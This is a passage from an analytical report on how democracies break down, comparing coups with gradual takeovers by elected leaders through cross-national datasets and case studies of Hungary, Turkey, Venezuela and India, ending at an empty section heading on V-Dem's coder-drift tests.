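Two newer datasets record what leaders did, which V-Dem's scores cannot show directly. *Incumbent takeovers* (Baturo and Tolstrup 2023) combines 11 existing datasets with the authors' own research and identifies 495 takeover events by 279 leaders in 132 countries between 1918 and 2019. These events include both sudden and gradual expansions of power. Leaders average almost two events each, so the number of leaders is the better numerator for forecasting how often someone takes over.

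That comes to 2.7 leaders a year, compared with 3.7 successful coups a year from 1950 to 2010 in Powell and Thyne's data. So the worldwide rate of takeovers from inside the executive has been of the same order as the rate of successful coups, though the datasets cover different periods.

Baturo and Tolstrup deliberately cover autocracies as well as democracies, so neither figure measures the yearly risk to a democracy. Their examples include Xi Jinping in China and Viktor Orbán in Hungary. Dividing their 279 leaders by the roughly 4,700 democracy-years since 1900 would give a rate of 6%, which is far too high because many of those leaders never governed a democracy.

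*Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith 2024) covers only self-coups and finds 147 between 1950 and 2022, again in both democracies and autocracies. That is about two a year, a little over half the rate of successful coups. Self-coups contribute to the gap because they can appear in V-Dem's data but never in Powell and Thyne's.

A forecast can still include the excluded self-coups. If the ratio of self-coups to ordinary coups were the same in democracies as it is worldwide, including them would raise the rate of sudden seizures in democracies from 0.6% to about 0.9% a year. The breakdown hazard would then be about 1.6 times that rate, instead of 2.4 times. The assumption about the ratio is untested, but matching each of Goldsmith's 147 events to the country's regime type at the time would settle it.

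## Why do elected leaders now end democracies more often than coup plotters do?

Elected leaders now end democracies more often than coup plotters do mainly because successful coups against democracies became much rarer after the Cold War. Some datasets also show takeovers by elected leaders becoming more common, and none shows them declining as coups did. We therefore need to explain both why coups became rarer and why the same changes did not stop elected leaders.

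### Coups fell and takeovers did not

*Is democracy in danger?* sorts 195 democratic breakdowns by who caused them. In each case, a country lost either its status as a democracy on the Polity index or its "free" rating from Freedom House, a nonprofit that grades political rights and civil liberties. A breakdown counts as a coup if armed or security forces helped remove an elected government by using or threatening violence, and as a takeover if an elected leader undermined basic features of democracy, usually by abolishing or manipulating elections. Both definitions come from Milan Svolik's *Which Democracies Will Last?* (2014), whose own figures are in the top row of the table. The Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy, which tracks whether countries hold competitive elections, uses its own classification.

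| Source of the breakdowns | Period | Coups | Takeovers by elected leaders | Other causes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Svolik | 1789–2008 | 61% | 30% | 9% |
| Lexical Index | From the early 1800s | 51% | 39% | 10% |
| Polity | From the early 1800s | 44% | 49% | 8% |
| Freedom House | From 1972 | 23% | 76% | 1% |

The Freedom House data has the lowest share of coups partly because its ratings start in 1972, too late for many Cold War coups. A country also enters the count if it falls only from "free" to "partly free", which probably adds more cases of the partial damage that elected leaders do.

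On all three indices in *Is democracy in danger?*, coups have become less frequent than takeovers by elected leaders in recent decades. This is because coups fell sharply; takeovers did not reach an unusual level. A real increase in takeovers is more plausible in V-Dem's data, where the overall rate of democratic breakdown has risen in recent years, while most other measures are flat or falling.

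Some of these classifications are debatable. In 1951 Panama's president dissolved parliament and set aside the constitution, which provoked a coup against him. *Is democracy in danger?* counts this as a takeover because the president acted first.

*Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig 2018) records how more than 1,900 regimes in 197 countries and territories ended between 1789 and 2016. It defines a regime as the formal and informal rules that determine who holds power, so its data include cases where one dictatorship replaced another. Coups were the most common way for a regime to end over the whole period. They peaked in the 1840s and 1850s, the 1930s, and the 1960s and 1970s, then declined rapidly.

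The largest category in the data is a catch-all for changes that sitting rulers directed, such as mergers between monarchies and colonial transfers to self-rule. In *Regime Transitions Revisited* (Djuve 2021), which uses a version of the data that runs to 2017, incumbents led more than half of all regime changes since the mid-1990s. That figure includes leaders who made their countries more democratic, so it doesn't measure the share of democracies that their own leaders ended.

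The "self-coup" category in the same data is a closer match. It is broader than Bermeo's definition because it also covers leaders who abolish term limits, restrict the opposition by law or rig elections that used to be fair. Djuve finds that these events have always been fairly rare but have not declined, so here too the big change is in coups.

### Democracies outgrow coups but perhaps not takeovers

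Part of the decline in coups could come from democracies getting older. Political scientists call a democracy consolidated once it is no longer in serious danger of collapse. Nobody can observe this directly, so Svolik infers it from how long democracies survive.

He uses a change-point model, which looks for an age at which the risk of breakdown drops. In simplified form, a democracy has a yearly risk of *h*₁ until it reaches age *τ*, and *h*₂ after that. The model estimates *τ* and both risks from the data, while accounting for other differences between countries. If *h*₂ is lower than *h*₁ by a large, lasting and statistically significant amount, democracies consolidate at about age *τ*.

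Svolik looked for such a drop separately for coups and takeovers. In *The hunt for stable democracy* (2014), a summary of the research, he counts 90 breakdowns: 55 coups, 27 takeovers, six during civil wars and two during popular uprisings. The yearly risk of a coup falls from about 1 in 33 for a new democracy to about 1 in 200 after roughly two decades. At the higher rate, a democracy would have a 46% chance of falling to a coup in its first 20 years, compared with about 10% over the next 20 at the lower rate.

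He found no such drop for takeovers. But democracies may become somewhat safer from their own leaders over time, and 27 cases may be too few for the model to detect it. The result for coups has a different weakness. Countries prone to coups tend to lose their democracies early, so the survivors may include many that were never at much risk. The model can adjust for this only as far as it includes the characteristics that make a country prone to coups.

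The age of democracies also cannot explain why coups became rarer when the Cold War ended. Many countries had only just become democracies in the early 1990s, so by Svolik's estimates they should have been at their most vulnerable. Some did fall to coups. *Dilemmas of Democratic Consolidation* (Ulfelder 2010) notes that Thailand had been a democracy for fifteen years, and was fairly rich, when its army seized power in 2006. But the coup rate across all democracies was lower than it had been during the Cold War.

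The economy alone probably does not explain the shift from coups to takeovers by elected leaders. Svolik finds that poverty and stagnation raise the risk of both. Djuve likewise finds that economic crises make leaders more likely to expand their power, and reports no sign that crises push them to democratize.

According to Svolik, coups are most likely in democracies that used to be military dictatorships, while takeovers by incumbent leaders are most likely in new democracies with a presidential constitution or plentiful natural resources. He concludes that coups bring down governments too weak to resist force, and that incumbents carry out takeovers when they have accumulated too much power.

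Ko Maeda had already separated coups from takeovers by elected leaders in *Two Modes of Democratic Breakdown* (2010). Maeda used a competing-risks analysis, which estimates a separate hazard for each because a democracy that ends one way leaves the data before it can end the other way. This shows which conditions raise each risk, whereas Svolik also looks for the age at which a risk drops. Lueders and Lust report that Maeda found a higher risk of breakdown in presidential systems, which fits Svolik's result for takeovers.

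Separate hazard rates for coups and takeovers by elected leaders are harder to interpret if one kind of breakdown prevents or provokes the other. Mohamed Morsi, elected president of Egypt in June 2012, soon gave himself sweeping powers by decree and replaced key generals, judges and prosecutors. The army removed him in July 2013, and Svolik points out that nobody will know whether he would have allowed another competitive election. If coups had often cut takeovers short like this, takeovers should have become more common as coups declined. On most measures they haven't, although something else may have been holding leaders back.

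The threat of a coup can also give a leader a reason to seize more power. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* (2022) that leaders make their countries less democratic to protect themselves from disloyal insiders. If this were the main motive, takeovers by leaders already in office should have declined along with coups.

### Foreign governments punish coups more readily

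The change around 1990 most likely came from international pressure on coup leaders to hold elections. Goemans and Marinov found in *Electoral Reversals* (2011) that before then, the vast majority of successful coups installed a leader who held on to power. Afterwards, most led to competitive elections.

A general who expects to face an election soon after a coup has less reason to attempt one, which could explain why there are fewer coups. But Goemans and Marinov studied what happened after successful coups, so their results don't show how many plotters the pressure to hold elections deterred.

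Unlike a coup, a leader's use of legal means to weaken democracy gives foreign governments no obvious moment to respond. American law, for example, restricts aid to a country after its military deposes an elected leader, but packing a court or rewriting an election law does not trigger that restriction. Gradual takeovers plausibly escape penalties for this reason, but showing this would require comparing donors' responses to coups with their responses to gradual takeovers that did similar damage to democracy.

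Some indirect evidence suggests that coups are more costly than changes led by incumbents. Djuve finds that economic output stays lower for up to a decade after the irregular removal of a leader, a category that includes coups. After incumbent-led changes, the effect is clear only in the first year. Sanctions might be part of the reason, but so might the domestic disruption a coup causes.

### The advantages of already being in office

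Foreign pressure could explain the decline in coups. The advantages of incumbency could explain why takeovers did not decline with them.

A sitting leader already appoints officials, controls budgets and commands the police, while coup plotters have to capture these powers first. How much these powers help a leader take over depends on the other branches of government. Djuve tested this with V-Dem's measures of how strongly courts and legislatures constrain the executive, and found that takeovers were most likely where the constraints were of medium strength. She argues that a leader who faces almost no constraints has little reason to seize more power and one who faces strong constraints has little chance of succeeding, while medium constraints are restrictive enough to be worth removing and weak enough to remove.

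The pattern held when Djuve controlled for middling levels of democracy, and the same constraints did not predict coups or uprisings. These results are the strongest statistical evidence for any of the incumbent's advantages, though her data also include dictators who increased their power in one-party states.

All the takeovers in this analysis happened in countries scoring below 0.75 on the EDI. Countries above 0.75 may still be at risk, because a gradual takeover lowers the score along the way. Hungary's EDI was 0.86 when its leader began to undermine democracy, according to Williamson and colleagues. Its democracy broke down in 2018, just after Djuve's data end.

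Incumbents can also divide their opponents by moving in small, legal steps. Stopping a leader usually takes many people acting together, and any one step may look too minor or technical to unite them. By the time they agree that democracy is in danger, the leader may already control the main broadcasters and the courts. Williamson and colleagues describe leaders who attack different institutions at different stages to avoid provoking a united response.

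Cleary and Öztürk (2020), in *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown?*, studied how oppositions in five countries dealt with this uncertainty. Their work suggests that democracy is more likely to break down if opponents try to force the leader out by irregular means than if they wait for the next election. But waiting gives the leader more time to tilt that election. The comparison may make irregular resistance look worse than it is, because opponents are more likely to resort to it against a leader who is already determined to end democracy.

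A leader who dismantles democracy in small steps can still fail. Williamson and colleagues matched five democracies that survived such a leader with similar ones that did not. In every survivor, the leader made serious mistakes. Economic mismanagement and corruption set off protests, the leader responded badly, and voters or the legislature removed the leader from office. These leaders had overestimated their popularity and underestimated the remaining checks on their power. Such case studies can show how opponents miss their chance to stop a leader, but nine cases are too few to measure how much moving slowly improves a leader's odds.

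Elected leaders can also keep their voters' support while weakening democracy. Someone who dislikes what a president is doing to the courts may still prefer that president to the other party, whereas a general who seizes power has no electorate to rely on. In a US survey experiment published in 2020, Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik asked people to choose between hypothetical candidates. Only a small minority were willing to abandon their own party's candidate for taking an undemocratic position. The experiment is evidence that partisan tolerance exists, but it did not measure how many democracies that tolerance has helped to end.

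The cross-country evidence is about a different attitude, general support for democracy. *Is democracy in danger?* discusses a study by Christopher Claassen that combines surveys from 1988 to 2017. In that study, a large, permanent fall in support (one standard deviation) was followed by a long-term drop of 8 to 12 points in V-Dem's LDI on a 100-point scale. *Is democracy in danger?* accepts that falling support might contribute to breakdowns in weak democracies, but doubts that it explains the recent declines in most liberal ones. Voters can also sincerely support democracy and still excuse undemocratic acts by their own side, which surveys that measure only support would miss.

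Coup plotters have to recruit in secret. An officer will usually join only if enough others seem likely to, but anyone the plotters approach could report them. They also have to move all at once, and if they fail they may face prison or death. A president who loses a vote on a new court law can try again next year. This argument fits the roughly 50% failure rate of coup attempts, but there is no comparable list of failed gradual takeovers to test it against. It also can't explain the decline in coups on its own, since plotters faced the same problem in the 1960s, when coups were common.

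### Coups in the Sahel and a power grab by Peru's Congress

Coups have partly returned, most visibly in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. Soldiers removed elected presidents in Mali in 2020, Burkina Faso in 2022 and Niger in 2023. Mali and Burkina Faso each had a second coup within about a year, but those coups removed unelected governments, so they do not count toward the risk for democracies.

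Even with these events, coups against democracies remain less common than during the Cold War. Adding Myanmar's coup in 2021 gives four from 2015 to 2023. If all four countries were democracies and there were no other cases, that is about 0.5% of democracies a year, close to the average since the Cold War. All four coups came in the last four of those nine years, though, and Djuve and colleagues found that coups come in waves, so a quiet period may not last. Coups were also relatively uncommon around 1900, decades before the peaks of the 1930s and 1960s. If foreign pressure kept coups rare after 1990, a loss of donor pressure or new backers for juntas could make them more common again.

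Congress has been the main force behind Peru's wider democratic decline, so the case is neither a coup nor a takeover by the leader. President Pedro Castillo did try to dissolve Congress and rule by decree in December 2022, but Congress removed him the same day. In 2024 it removed two members of the board that appoints judges and prosecutors, and in 2025 it ousted Castillo's successor, Dina Boluarte. Riedl and colleagues (2025) list elite collusion alongside executive aggrandizement, and collusion better describes party leaders in a legislature who weaken the courts together. A forecaster who attributes every decline without a coup to the president would put Peru in the wrong reference class.

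## How did leaders gain control in Hungary, Turkey, Venezuela and India?

All four leaders won power in elections and then used their offices to weaken whatever might have stopped them. Viktor Orbán started with Hungary's constitutional court, and Hugo Chávez with Venezuela's Congress. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan first had to deal with Turkey's army, which had overthrown elected governments before. In India, Narendra Modi has kept the existing constitution, but his government has pressured journalists, civil society groups and opposition politicians. Soldiers tried and failed to overthrow Chávez in 2002 and Erdoğan in 2016.

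### Hungary: what a two-thirds majority could do

Orbán's Fidesz party and a small ally won 53% of the party-list vote in April 2010. Hungary's electoral system turned that into 263 of the 386 seats in parliament. Amending or replacing the constitution required 258 votes and no referendum, so Orbán could do either as long as no more than five of the two parties' members defected.

Hungary's Constitutional Court was the first check on power that Fidesz removed. Judges had been nominated by a committee with one member from each party in parliament, which forced governments to bargain with the opposition. In the summer of 2010, Fidesz changed the committee's makeup so that the party could nominate judges alone. When the court struck down a retroactive tax that autumn, parliament took away most of the court's power to review budget and tax laws. Parliament then enlarged the court from 11 judges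 to 15 and chose the new ones.

Fidesz passed a new constitution in April 2011. Williamson and colleagues describe the process as hasty and done without input from the opposition or the public. A related law lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62, which pushed out about a tenth of them. The Constitutional Court and the European Union's Court of Justice ruled against this law in 2012, but by then other judges had taken many of the senior posts. In 2013 Fidesz amended the constitution to stop the Constitutional Court from reviewing the content of constitutional amendments.

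Parliament also created a Media Council in 2010 and filled all five seats with Fidesz nominees on nine-year terms. Orbán took longer to gain control of the private press and needed friendly businesspeople to buy it up. In 2018 they gave more than 400 news outlets to a single pro-government foundation, and the government exempted the deal from competition review.

A 2011 election law cut Hungary's parliament to 199 seats, redrew the districts and abolished the second round of voting, which had given opposition parties a chance to unite behind one candidate. In 2014 Fidesz won 45% of the list vote and 133 seats, just enough for a two-thirds majority.

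Fidesz lost its two-thirds majority in a by-election in February 2015, and the following year a constitutional amendment against EU migrant quotas failed by two votes. The party won back its two-thirds majority in 2018. Starting in 2022, the EU withheld billions of euros from Hungary, long after the main changes to the courts and the election rules.

V-Dem's current release dates the start of Hungary's decline to 2010 and the breakdown of its democracy to 2018. Hungary's LDI fell from about 0.77 in 2009 to 0.32 in 2025. Nord and colleagues put the drop at 0.451, the largest of the 44 declines under way at the end of 2025. Burkina Faso, which had two military coups in 2022, had a smaller drop of 0.408, though Hungary also started from a higher score.

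Orbán lost the election of April 12, 2026, and conceded the same night. Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz insider, led his Tisza party to more than two-thirds of the seats, helped by the same election rules that had enlarged Fidesz's majorities. Magyar became prime minister in May with the votes to amend the constitution, which matters because Orbán's choices for president, chief prosecutor and the Constitutional Court had terms running well past the election.

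V-Dem's scores stop at the end of 2025, so the next release will be the first to reflect the change of government. A rise of 0.03 in the EDI would end the autocratization episode. The 2018 breakdown would still count, even though the leader responsible for it later lost an election and left office.

### Turkey: a decline that began before the coup attempt

An elected party had turned repressive in Turkey before. The Democrat Party won a majority in 1950 and became steadily harsher until officers overthrew it in 1960. Maerz and colleagues use Turkey to check their dataset against the historical record. The dataset correctly records an autocratization episode under the Democrat Party, while two widely used binary datasets record no change. V-Dem already classed Turkey as an autocracy at the time, so this episode is not one of the 96 that began in democracies.

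All the datasets record a transition to democracy after Turkey's 1960 coup and a breakdown of democracy when the army took over again in 1980. Only Polity treats the military's intervention around 1970 as the end of democracy. Maerz and colleagues follow the other datasets because the intervention brought no major political change.

Erdoğan's Justice and Development Party (AKP) won its first majority in 2002 and promised democratic reforms in the hope of joining the EU. Maerz and colleagues note that human rights violations increased once the EU started making membership depend on actual reforms.

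Turkey's start date of 2007 is hard to interpret because the army and judges were trying to remove the government around that time. In April 2007 the army posted a statement online that threatened to intervene over the choice of president by the governing party, the AKP. The party called an early election and won 47% of the vote. In 2008 the country's chief prosecutor asked the Constitutional Court to ban the AKP, and six of the 11 judges voted to do so, one short of the number required. The EDI fell during these years, but the score doesn't separate the government's contribution to the fall from that of the army and judges.

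Over the next few years, prosecutors put hundreds of officers on trial for alleged coup plots, often with evidence that courts later found to be fabricated. The trials broke the army's hold on politics. In September 2010, 58% of voters approved constitutional changes that enlarged both the Constitutional Court and the board that appoints judges. Supporters said the changes would bring Turkey closer to European standards, and parts of the package did. The changes also opened many judicial posts to new appointees.

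In 2013 police cracked down on the protests that began in Istanbul's Gezi Park. That December, prosecutors opened a corruption investigation into people close to the government. The government responded by reassigning thousands of police officers and giving the justice minister more control over the judges' board. Erdoğan moved from prime minister to president in August 2014, and the dataset dates the breakdown to that year.

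The coup attempt of July 15, 2016, came two years after Turkey stopped being a democracy by V-Dem's rules. More than 240 people died resisting it. Erdoğan declared a state of emergency that lasted two years, during which the government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees by decree. It suspended over 2,700 judges on the first day after the attempt, far too quickly to have investigated them individually. In November police arrested the leaders of the main pro-Kurdish party, the third largest in parliament.

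Turkey was still under emergency rule in April 2017 when 51.4% of voters, according to the official count, approved a switch to a presidential system. The change abolished the office of prime minister and let the president issue decrees and appoint ministers without parliament's consent. On the day of the vote, the election board decided to accept ballots that lacked the official stamp. The opposition demanded a rerun but did not get one.

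Opposition candidates could still win, at least in cities. Ekrem İmamoğlu won the Istanbul mayoral election in March 2019 by about 13,000 votes. The election board annulled the result, and he won the rerun by about 800,000. In March 2025 his university canceled his degree, and presidential candidates must have one. Police detained him the next day. A court jailed him on corruption charges the day his party chose him as its presidential candidate. His trial, with some 400 defendants, opened in March 2026.

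Turkey dropped off V-Dem's list of autocratizing countries despite these events. Its EDI was already down to 0.29 in 2025 and its LDI to 0.11, and a government with scores that low can keep jailing rivals without starting a new episode.

The dates and outcome of an episode also depend on the threshold for starting one. When Williamson and colleagues raised it from a yearly fall of 0.01 to one of 0.05, Turkey's decline under Erdoğan lasted only one year, 2008, and the dataset counted Turkey as a democracy that survived. Venezuela's decline lasted only from 1999 to 2000, and it also counted as a democracy that survived. Hungary's started in 2014, three years after Orbán's constitution. Williamson and colleagues reject the stricter threshold because these results contradict what happened in well-known cases.

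The stricter rule does fail, but Turkey is not an independent test of the standard rule, because Maerz and colleagues chose their thresholds with individual countries' histories in mind. A better test would use obscure democratic declines that nobody looked at when setting the rules.

### Venezuela: from a new constitution to open force

Venezuela had been a democracy since around 1960, much longer than most of its neighbors. Chávez, then an army officer, led a failed coup against the government in February 1992. Maerz and colleagues list an autocratization episode that year that Venezuelan democracy survived. Chávez later ran for president and won in December 1998.

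Chávez's opponents held most of Venezuela's Congress, and the constitution included no procedure for replacing it with a new one. Chávez called a referendum on electing a constituent assembly, the Supreme Court allowed it, and his supporters won more than 90% of the assembly's seats in July 1999. Within weeks, the assembly had claimed the power to dismiss judges and stripped Congress of most of its role. A majority of the Supreme Court accepted this, and the court's president resigned in protest.

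Voters approved the new constitution in December 1999. It replaced the two chambers of Congress with one, which favored the president whenever his party had a majority, according to Age of Revolutions' *Hugo Chavez and retinue* (2026). It also extended the president's term from five years to six and let him run for a second term immediately, instead of waiting ten years. Chávez also made heavy use of enabling laws, which let him rule by decree for a limited period.

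Officers and business leaders removed Chávez on April 11, 2002. Their interim president, Pedro Carmona, dissolved the legislature and the Supreme Court, and troops loyal to Chávez put him back in office within about two days. That winter, managers and workers at the state oil company went on strike to force him out. He dismissed about 18,000 of them and replaced them with people he trusted. Gombata (2020) argues that clashes like the 2002 coup weakened the democratic parts of the system and strengthened its authoritarian side. If so, Chávez's opponents also contributed to the decline of democracy, though he had replaced the constitution before they tried to remove him.

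Venezuela's courts lost most of their remaining independence after 2004, when a new law enlarged the supreme court from 20 judges to 32 and let Chávez's majority in the legislature choose the additional ones. In 2009 Judge María Lourdes Afiuni ordered the conditional release of a businessman whom the state had held in pretrial detention for longer than the law allowed. Caracas Chronicles' *The Playbook and the Memoir of Venezuela’s Demise* (2025) recounts that Chávez went on national television, called her a criminal and demanded a 30-year sentence. Police arrested her the next day. After that, other judges had little doubt that they could be jailed for ruling against the government.

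But in December 2007 voters narrowly rejected a package of constitutional changes that would have let Chávez run for re-election indefinitely, and he accepted the result. He won the same change to term limits in another referendum 14 months later.

It is hard to say exactly when Venezuela stopped being a democracy. Williamson and colleagues' test implies that its decline had begun by 1999 and that democracy broke down some time after 2000. *The Illiberal Experience in Venezuela* traces the dismantling of the rule of law from 1999 to 2007. Gombata thinks there was no clear breaking point, because the system under Chávez was a hybrid from the start, though it leaned democratic.

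Chávez died in 2013. In December 2015, the opposition to his successor, Nicolás Maduro, won 112 of the legislature's 167 seats, just enough for a two-thirds majority. Before the new members took their seats, the outgoing legislature appointed 13 supreme court judges. The court suspended three opposition members over alleged vote buying, which removed the two-thirds majority, and then declared everything the legislature passed to be void.

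In March 2017 Venezuela's supreme court took over the legislature's powers outright. This was the closest any of the four countries came to a self-coup. Even the attorney general, a longtime supporter of Chávez, called the ruling a break with the constitution, and the court withdrew part of it within days. More than 100 people died in the protests that followed. Maduro then held an election, boycotted by the opposition, for a new constituent assembly. The assembly dismissed the attorney general at its first session and took over lawmaking two weeks later.

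After the presidential election of July 28, 2024, the electoral council announced that Maduro had won but never published results for individual polling stations. The opposition had collected printed tallies from more than 80% of the voting machines, and these gave its candidate, Edmundo González, about two-thirds of the vote. Security forces arrested roughly 2,000 people in the weeks after the election. Maduro began a third term in January 2025, and González went into exile in Spain.

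American forces captured and detained Maduro on January 3, 2026. Broad Horizon's *1999-3 January 2026* ends its account of Venezuela's long collapse with his capture. His vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president with the supreme court's backing. Removing Maduro did not by itself remove the judges, officers and officials who had kept him in power. At the end of 2025, Venezuela had an EDI of 0.18 and an LDI of 0.04, ranking 170th out of 179 countries on the LDI.

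### India: pressure without a new constitution

India is the most disputed of the four cases, partly because its formal institutions have changed the least. Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) won a majority in 2014 and a larger one in 2019. Nord and colleagues describe a slow, systematic decline in freedom of expression and media independence, with harassment of critical journalists and attacks on civil society and the opposition.

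In India, most of the pressure on critics has come through ordinary laws and government agencies. Groups that receive money from abroad need a license, and the government has canceled thousands of them. Amnesty International stopped its work in India in 2020 after the authorities froze its bank accounts. A 2019 amendment to the main antiterrorism law lets the government label individuals as terrorists without a trial. Tax officers searched the BBC's offices in Delhi and Mumbai in February 2023, weeks after it broadcast a documentary critical of Modi.

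Opposition leaders have faced prosecution too. In March 2023 a court in Gujarat, Modi's home state, sentenced Rahul Gandhi of the Congress party to two years in prison for defamation, and he lost his seat in parliament the next day. The Supreme Court suspended the conviction that August, and he regained his seat. In March 2024, shortly before the general election, federal investigators arrested Arvind Kejriwal, an opposition leader and the chief minister of Delhi, on corruption charges. The Supreme Court released him for three weeks to campaign.

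Courts have also blocked some of the government's bigger changes. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a constitutional amendment that would have given the government a larger say in choosing judges, and in February 2024 it ended a system of anonymous political donations that had mostly benefited the BJP. Venezuela's courts have done nothing similar for two decades. But the Indian court took more than six years to rule on the donation system, and the BJP raised money through it in the meantime.

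In V-Dem's current release, India's decline starts in 2009, five years before Modi took office. Its LDI has fallen by 0.309 since 2008, to 0.26 in 2025. Using the previous release, The Wire (2025) reported a drop of 0.288. The difference is small and could come from revisions to earlier scores.

V-Dem has classed India as an electoral autocracy since 2017. (The text of Nord and colleagues' report says "electoral democracy since 2017", but this looks like a slip, since its table lists India as an electoral autocracy.) India is not among the 21 countries so close to the boundary that measurement error could have changed their classification. However, this only rules out error that V-Dem's model can estimate, which would not include a bias shared by most of the experts who rate India.

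The Indian government rejects the classification. After V-Dem announced it in 2021, the foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, accused foreign raters of hypocrisy and of appointing themselves judges of the world. He mostly attacked their motives, which doesn't settle whether the scores are right. A stronger argument is that voters can still punish the government in elections.

In India's 2024 election, the BJP campaigned for a much larger majority but won only 240 of the 543 elected seats, 63 fewer than in 2019 and 32 short of a majority. Modi stayed in office with the help of two regional parties. The result is good evidence that the BJP could not choose the outcome and that opposition votes still counted. It is weaker evidence that the contest was fair, since a party can lose ground in an unfair contest that favors it, as Orbán's did in 2026 after V-Dem had classed his government as autocratic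 for eight years.

Voter registration in India has since become a major dispute. In 2025 the Election Commission required voters in Bihar to prove their eligibility again, and its first draft of the new list left out about 6.5 million names. Officials said these were people who had died, moved away or been listed more than once. The opposition argued that the exercise would remove poor and Muslim voters in particular. Two years earlier, the government had strengthened its influence over the commission with a law that removed the chief justice from the panel that selects commissioners.

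### How the four cases compare

The scores below and the dates for Hungary and India come from V-Dem's current release. Turkey's dates come from Maerz and colleagues, and Venezuela's follow from Williamson and colleagues' test.

| | Hungary | Turkey | Venezuela | India |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First year of decline | 2010 | 2007 | 1999 or earlier | 2009 |
| Democratic breakdown | 2018 | 2014 | After 2000 | 2017 |
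| Years from onset to breakdown | 8 | 7 | Uncertain | 8 |
| EDI, 2025 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| LDI, 2025 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| Checks on the executive and rule of law, 2025 (0 to 1) | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.58 |
| Coup attempts against the leader | None | One, failed (2016) | One, failed (2002) | None |

Hungary's and India's EDI scores differ by 0.04, and each score has a standard deviation of about 0.05, so the two countries can't be ranked with any confidence. Turkey and Venezuela score clearly lower, especially on checks and the rule of law.

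The intervals are less uniform in other versions of the data than the seven and eight years given here. In Williamson and colleagues' release, Hungary's decline begins in 2006 and takes 12 years to reach breakdown, India's begins in 2000 and takes 17, and Turkey's begins in 2005 and takes eight. Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators write in the 2026 report that the start and end points of episodes are in many respects arbitrary, and the differing start dates for India support them.

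The breakdown dates are much more stable. They are the same in both releases for Hungary and India, and differ by only a year for Turkey. Forecasters using these cases should therefore trust the count of breakdowns more than estimates of how long a decline lasts before a breakdown.

Democracy broke down eight years after Orbán returned to power, 11 years after Erdoğan became prime minister and three years after Modi did. India's short interval partly reflects a decline that V-Dem's experts saw under the previous government, which also makes it harder to separate Modi's role from what he inherited.

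The four governments differed far more in their use of force than in their timing. Orbán's government relied on legislation, money and friendly business owners, and hardly ever jailed its main opponents. India's government has jailed some politicians, journalists and activists, though the Supreme Court has released several of them. In Turkey, the large-scale arrests came after the democratic breakdown. In Venezuela, the deadliest repression came under Maduro, once his side could no longer win a fair election. In both Turkey and Venezuela, leaders used mass repression to protect power they had already gained by other means.

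All four leaders needed many other people to cooperate. In Hungary, six defectors from the governing side could have blocked the new constitution. Erdoğan and Chávez met resistance inside the state, and each overcame it by dismissing and replacing huge numbers of people. Venezuela's oil company lost much of its expertise in Chávez's purge. In his last year in office, Orbán got only partial cooperation. Police banned the Budapest Pride march in June 2025 under a new law, but the city's mayor declared it a municipal event, roughly 100,000 or more people turned up, and the police let them march.

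They also needed voters, at least until they could control election results. In Williamson and colleagues' matched cases, the leaders who ended democracy appealed to ethnic or religious identity more often than those who failed, though with so few cases this might be a coincidence. Erdoğan combined Islamist rhetoric with hostility toward Kurds, while Rafael Correa presented himself as a technocrat in Ecuador, where democracy survived.

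A coup dataset misses nearly all of this. By Powell and Thyne's rules, there were only two coup attempts during these leaders' time in office, and both failed, because Carmona held power in Caracas for far less than the required seven days and the Turkish plotters never took it. (A call for a military uprising against Maduro in April 2019 is a borderline case.) Hungary and India have no entries for these years, yet by V-Dem's count democracy ended in all four countries.

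The two entries record Erdoğan and Chávez only as targets of coup attempts, though the attempts gave both men a reason to purge the state. Maduro's capture would not count as a coup, since American soldiers removed him.

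## Can expert-coded scores be trusted to count these episodes?

Expert-coded scores are good enough for counting democratic breakdowns, but less reliable for counting the onsets of decline. Much of the EDI is based on experts' ratings of matters such as press censorship and the harassment of journalists. If those experts have grown more pessimistic, scores could fall in countries where nothing has changed. Their pessimism could not explain the end of Venezuelan democracy, but it could push a country with a small decline past the total fall of 0.10 that counts as an episode.

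### Incumbents still lose elections about as often

Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, looked for signs of global democratic decline in indicators that need little judgment. They call an indicator objective if qualified people with the same information would give the same answer. Such people would agree on who won an election but might disagree on whether it was free and fair.

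Leaders who ban parties or control the press usually do it to keep winning elections. Little and Meng therefore expect incumbents to lose less often if many leaders are succeeding at this. The table gives their main results.

| Indicator | Period | Trend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incumbent party loses the election | 1980–2020 | Rose until about 2000, then no clear trend |
| Winner's share of votes or seats | 1980–2020 | Generally fell |
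| Executive controls every lawmaking chamber | 1980–2020 | Over 70% of countries before the 1990s, about 55% around 2010 |
| Leaders try to evade term limits | 2000–2018 | 60 attempts in 234 opportunities, no clear trend |
| Journalists jailed | 1992–2021 | Rising since about 2000 |
| Journalists murdered | 1992–2021 | Falling since about 2008 |

Little and Meng also combined 12 indicators into an index. In 2020 it was close to its highest level ever, while the average scores from V-Dem and Freedom House had slipped. When weighted by population, the index starts to fall around 2018, mostly because of China and India.

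Little and Meng's suggested explanation is that coders' bias changes over time. If all coders see more news about failing democracies, they may all start to score more harshly. The recorded change in the average score would then equal the real change plus the change in their shared bias. V-Dem's statistical model corrects for coders who are always harsh, but assumes that each coder's standards stay constant. Little and Meng show that press and academic attention to backsliding grew a lot, though they acknowledge that this could also be because democracies really are declining.

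They dispute the claim of a worldwide trend of democratic decline, but they accept that Hungary and Venezuela declined. In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), they write that all sides agree breakdowns are happening in at least some countries.

A base rate does not depend on a worldwide trend, and global averages are not sensitive enough to test a base rate. From 1993 to 2019, about 11 democracies were in decline in an average year. Incumbents worldwide lost about a third of elections in the 2000s. If incumbents in those 11 countries lost only one election in ten, the loss rate would fall by 1.4 percentage points across some 180 countries, or by just under three points across democracies alone. A drop that small would not be visible in such a noisy series, so stable election results are compatible with a breakdown hazard of 1.5% a year.

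### V-Dem's tests for drifting coders

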